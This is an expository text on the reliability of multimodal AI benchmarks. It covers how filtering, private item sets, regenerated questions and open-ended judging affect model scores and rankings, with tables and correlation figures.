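MMGist provides the best argument for leaving flawed benchmarks alone. After Yuan and colleagues removed more than two thirds of the items, the 27 models stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the new ranking and the original. The top three did not change, and 21 models moved by at most one place. Someone who only wanted to know roughly which models are stronger could have used the unfiltered items.

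A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach than it sounds. The models ranged from small open ones to flagship products, with unfiltered scores from 39.7% to 77.3%, and almost any large set of questions would put them in roughly the right order. *DatBench* found that even random subsets of a benchmark quickly reach a high rank correlation when the models differ this much. MMGist's items are also in the unfiltered pool, so the two rankings share some data.

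Buyers more often have to choose between models with similar scores, and there the filtering made a difference:

| Model | Unfiltered items | MMGist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% (5th) | 49.8% (8th) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.6% (6th) | 54.1% (5th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 69.6% (7th) | 50.6% (7th) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 69.6% (8th) | 51.3% (6th) |

GPT-5 went from a lead of 0.4 points over Qwen to a deficit of 4.3.

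B-Clean changed the ranking on two of its three benchmarks, and both times GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place. On MedXpertQA-MM, they were nearly level before the cleaning and only two points apart after it, so the swap means little. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from 8.0 points ahead to 1.1 behind. The final gap is about five questions and could easily be chance, but the loss of the whole lead is harder to explain that way. Some of the loss may come from B-Clean's selection of questions, which most penalizes models that consistently repeat the answers they chose from the text alone. The results give some reason to distrust rankings of close competitors, but they don't suggest that flawed benchmarks rank strong models below weak ones.

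A benchmark can rank models perfectly even if its scores are not meaningful in themselves, because adding 20 points to every model's score would not change the order. Yuan and colleagues report that the average score on items from MMMU and MMMU-Pro fell from 72.9% to 40.3% after filtering. Neither figure measures the share of college-level questions that models can answer by reading the picture, because the first includes questions they can answer without it and the second leaves out questions that nearly all of them can answer with it.

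Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, and the saturation filter removes 80 of those 90 because other models also read them correctly. The model then scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. A hospital that wants to know how often the model will read a scan correctly needs the 90% figure, and can get it only from a representative sample of its own scans, including the easy ones.

A flawed benchmark can also rank models correctly. Companies that build better language models often build better image encoders too, so a test that mostly measures language may still put their models in the right order. The ranking stops being reliable once a developer trains on data that resembles the benchmark. An improvement like LLaVA-Video's on VSI-Bench, most of which also appeared when the model was tested without the video, could move a model well up a leaderboard.

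### Private tests

Public questions end up on websites that developers later use as training data, so Asadi and colleagues call for benchmarks that are private or regularly renewed. Scale Labs keeps all of the VISTA benchmark private. It has 758 prompts about images, and a judge marks each reply against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Each prompt had to challenge at least one prominent model, so the benchmark may disadvantage the models used for that check.

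Other designers publish some items and withhold the rest, so that a model that has memorised the public items should do worse on the private ones. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, found nearly the same ability estimates for 47 model configurations on its public and private items, with a correlation of about 0.97. No model did conspicuously better on the public items.

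A score gap between the public and private parts doesn't prove memorisation either, because one part may be harder. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests the use of software tools rather than image reading, illustrates the problem. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on its 500 public tasks than on its 500 private ones. With 500 tasks in each part and scores near 50%, sampling error alone can produce differences of about six points. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher on the public tasks, and open models averaged 3.8 points higher. The paper treats such differences as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination. *MMBU* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical images, compares the pictures in its public and private parts and finds that they cover a similar range, but cautions that this does not establish equal difficulty.

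Keeping a benchmark secret doesn't prevent knowledge shortcuts, and it makes the benchmark harder to check. Outsiders can't look for wrong labels, run the items without images or count how often "2" is the right answer. The secrecy is also only partial, because an evaluator who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the company's servers.

### Regenerated tests

A benchmark can also avoid overlap with training data by replacing its questions. *MMBench-Live* does this for MMBench with hardly any human work. Its software collects recent images from the web, and language models write a question, an answer and a plan for deriving the answer. Tools such as object detectors carry out the plan, and a text-only model works out a second answer from their output. The software keeps the question only if the two answers match.

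One update produces about 5,900 questions, takes one to two hours and costs about $30. The paper estimates that people would need one or two months to produce a set this size, and that it would cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. When people checked samples, 96.06% of the answers were correct, so a full set would contain roughly 230 wrong answers. Some designers may accept this error rate in a test they will soon replace, but it is too high for distinguishing between models that score above 90%.

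Old and new versions are only loosely comparable. The rank correlation between MMBench and *MMBench-Live* was 0.83, based on only six models. For scores on individual abilities, it was 0.43. The spatial questions in the new version also cover 36 relations, up from 18.

The paper also looks for signs of memorisation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was slightly more confident in its answers to MMBench questions in their original wording than in a paraphrase, by 0.0118 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the new questions, the difference was 0.0060. The new questions were written by models released after Qwen2.5-VL, so it can't have memorised them, and that difference must have another cause. The same cause may well account for about half of the MMBench difference.

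Computer-generated puzzles avoid wrong reference answers more completely, because the program that builds each puzzle also generates its solution. *PuzzleBench* (2025) generates new visual puzzles this way, though a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read charts or scans. *KBE-DME* (2025) makes existing questions about images harder by requiring more knowledge to answer them. This can postpone saturation, but the harder questions don't necessarily require a model to examine the image more carefully.

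### Open-ended tests

Designers can also drop the answer options. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, models scored higher with options than without them on every dataset and with every method. Without the video, they still kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy, though guessing would account for some of that.

The main drawback is the need for a judge to mark the answers. The judge in this study was very consistent. Over three rounds of marking, the scores typically varied by a few hundredths of a point and never by more than 0.65. That doesn't establish that its verdicts are right, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

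*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) changes the wording of the questions and keeps the images. One version is written directly from the picture, and every model scored lowest on that version. The paper points out that the lower scores could mean the questions were harder, so it also tested six open models without the images. They scored about 1% to 9%, which is strong evidence that these models could not answer from the text. The test does not support the paper's broader conclusion that the questions can't be answered from the text at all, because it covered only open models. MMMU-Pro's filter also relied on open models, and within two years stronger models could answer almost half of the benchmark's questions without the images.
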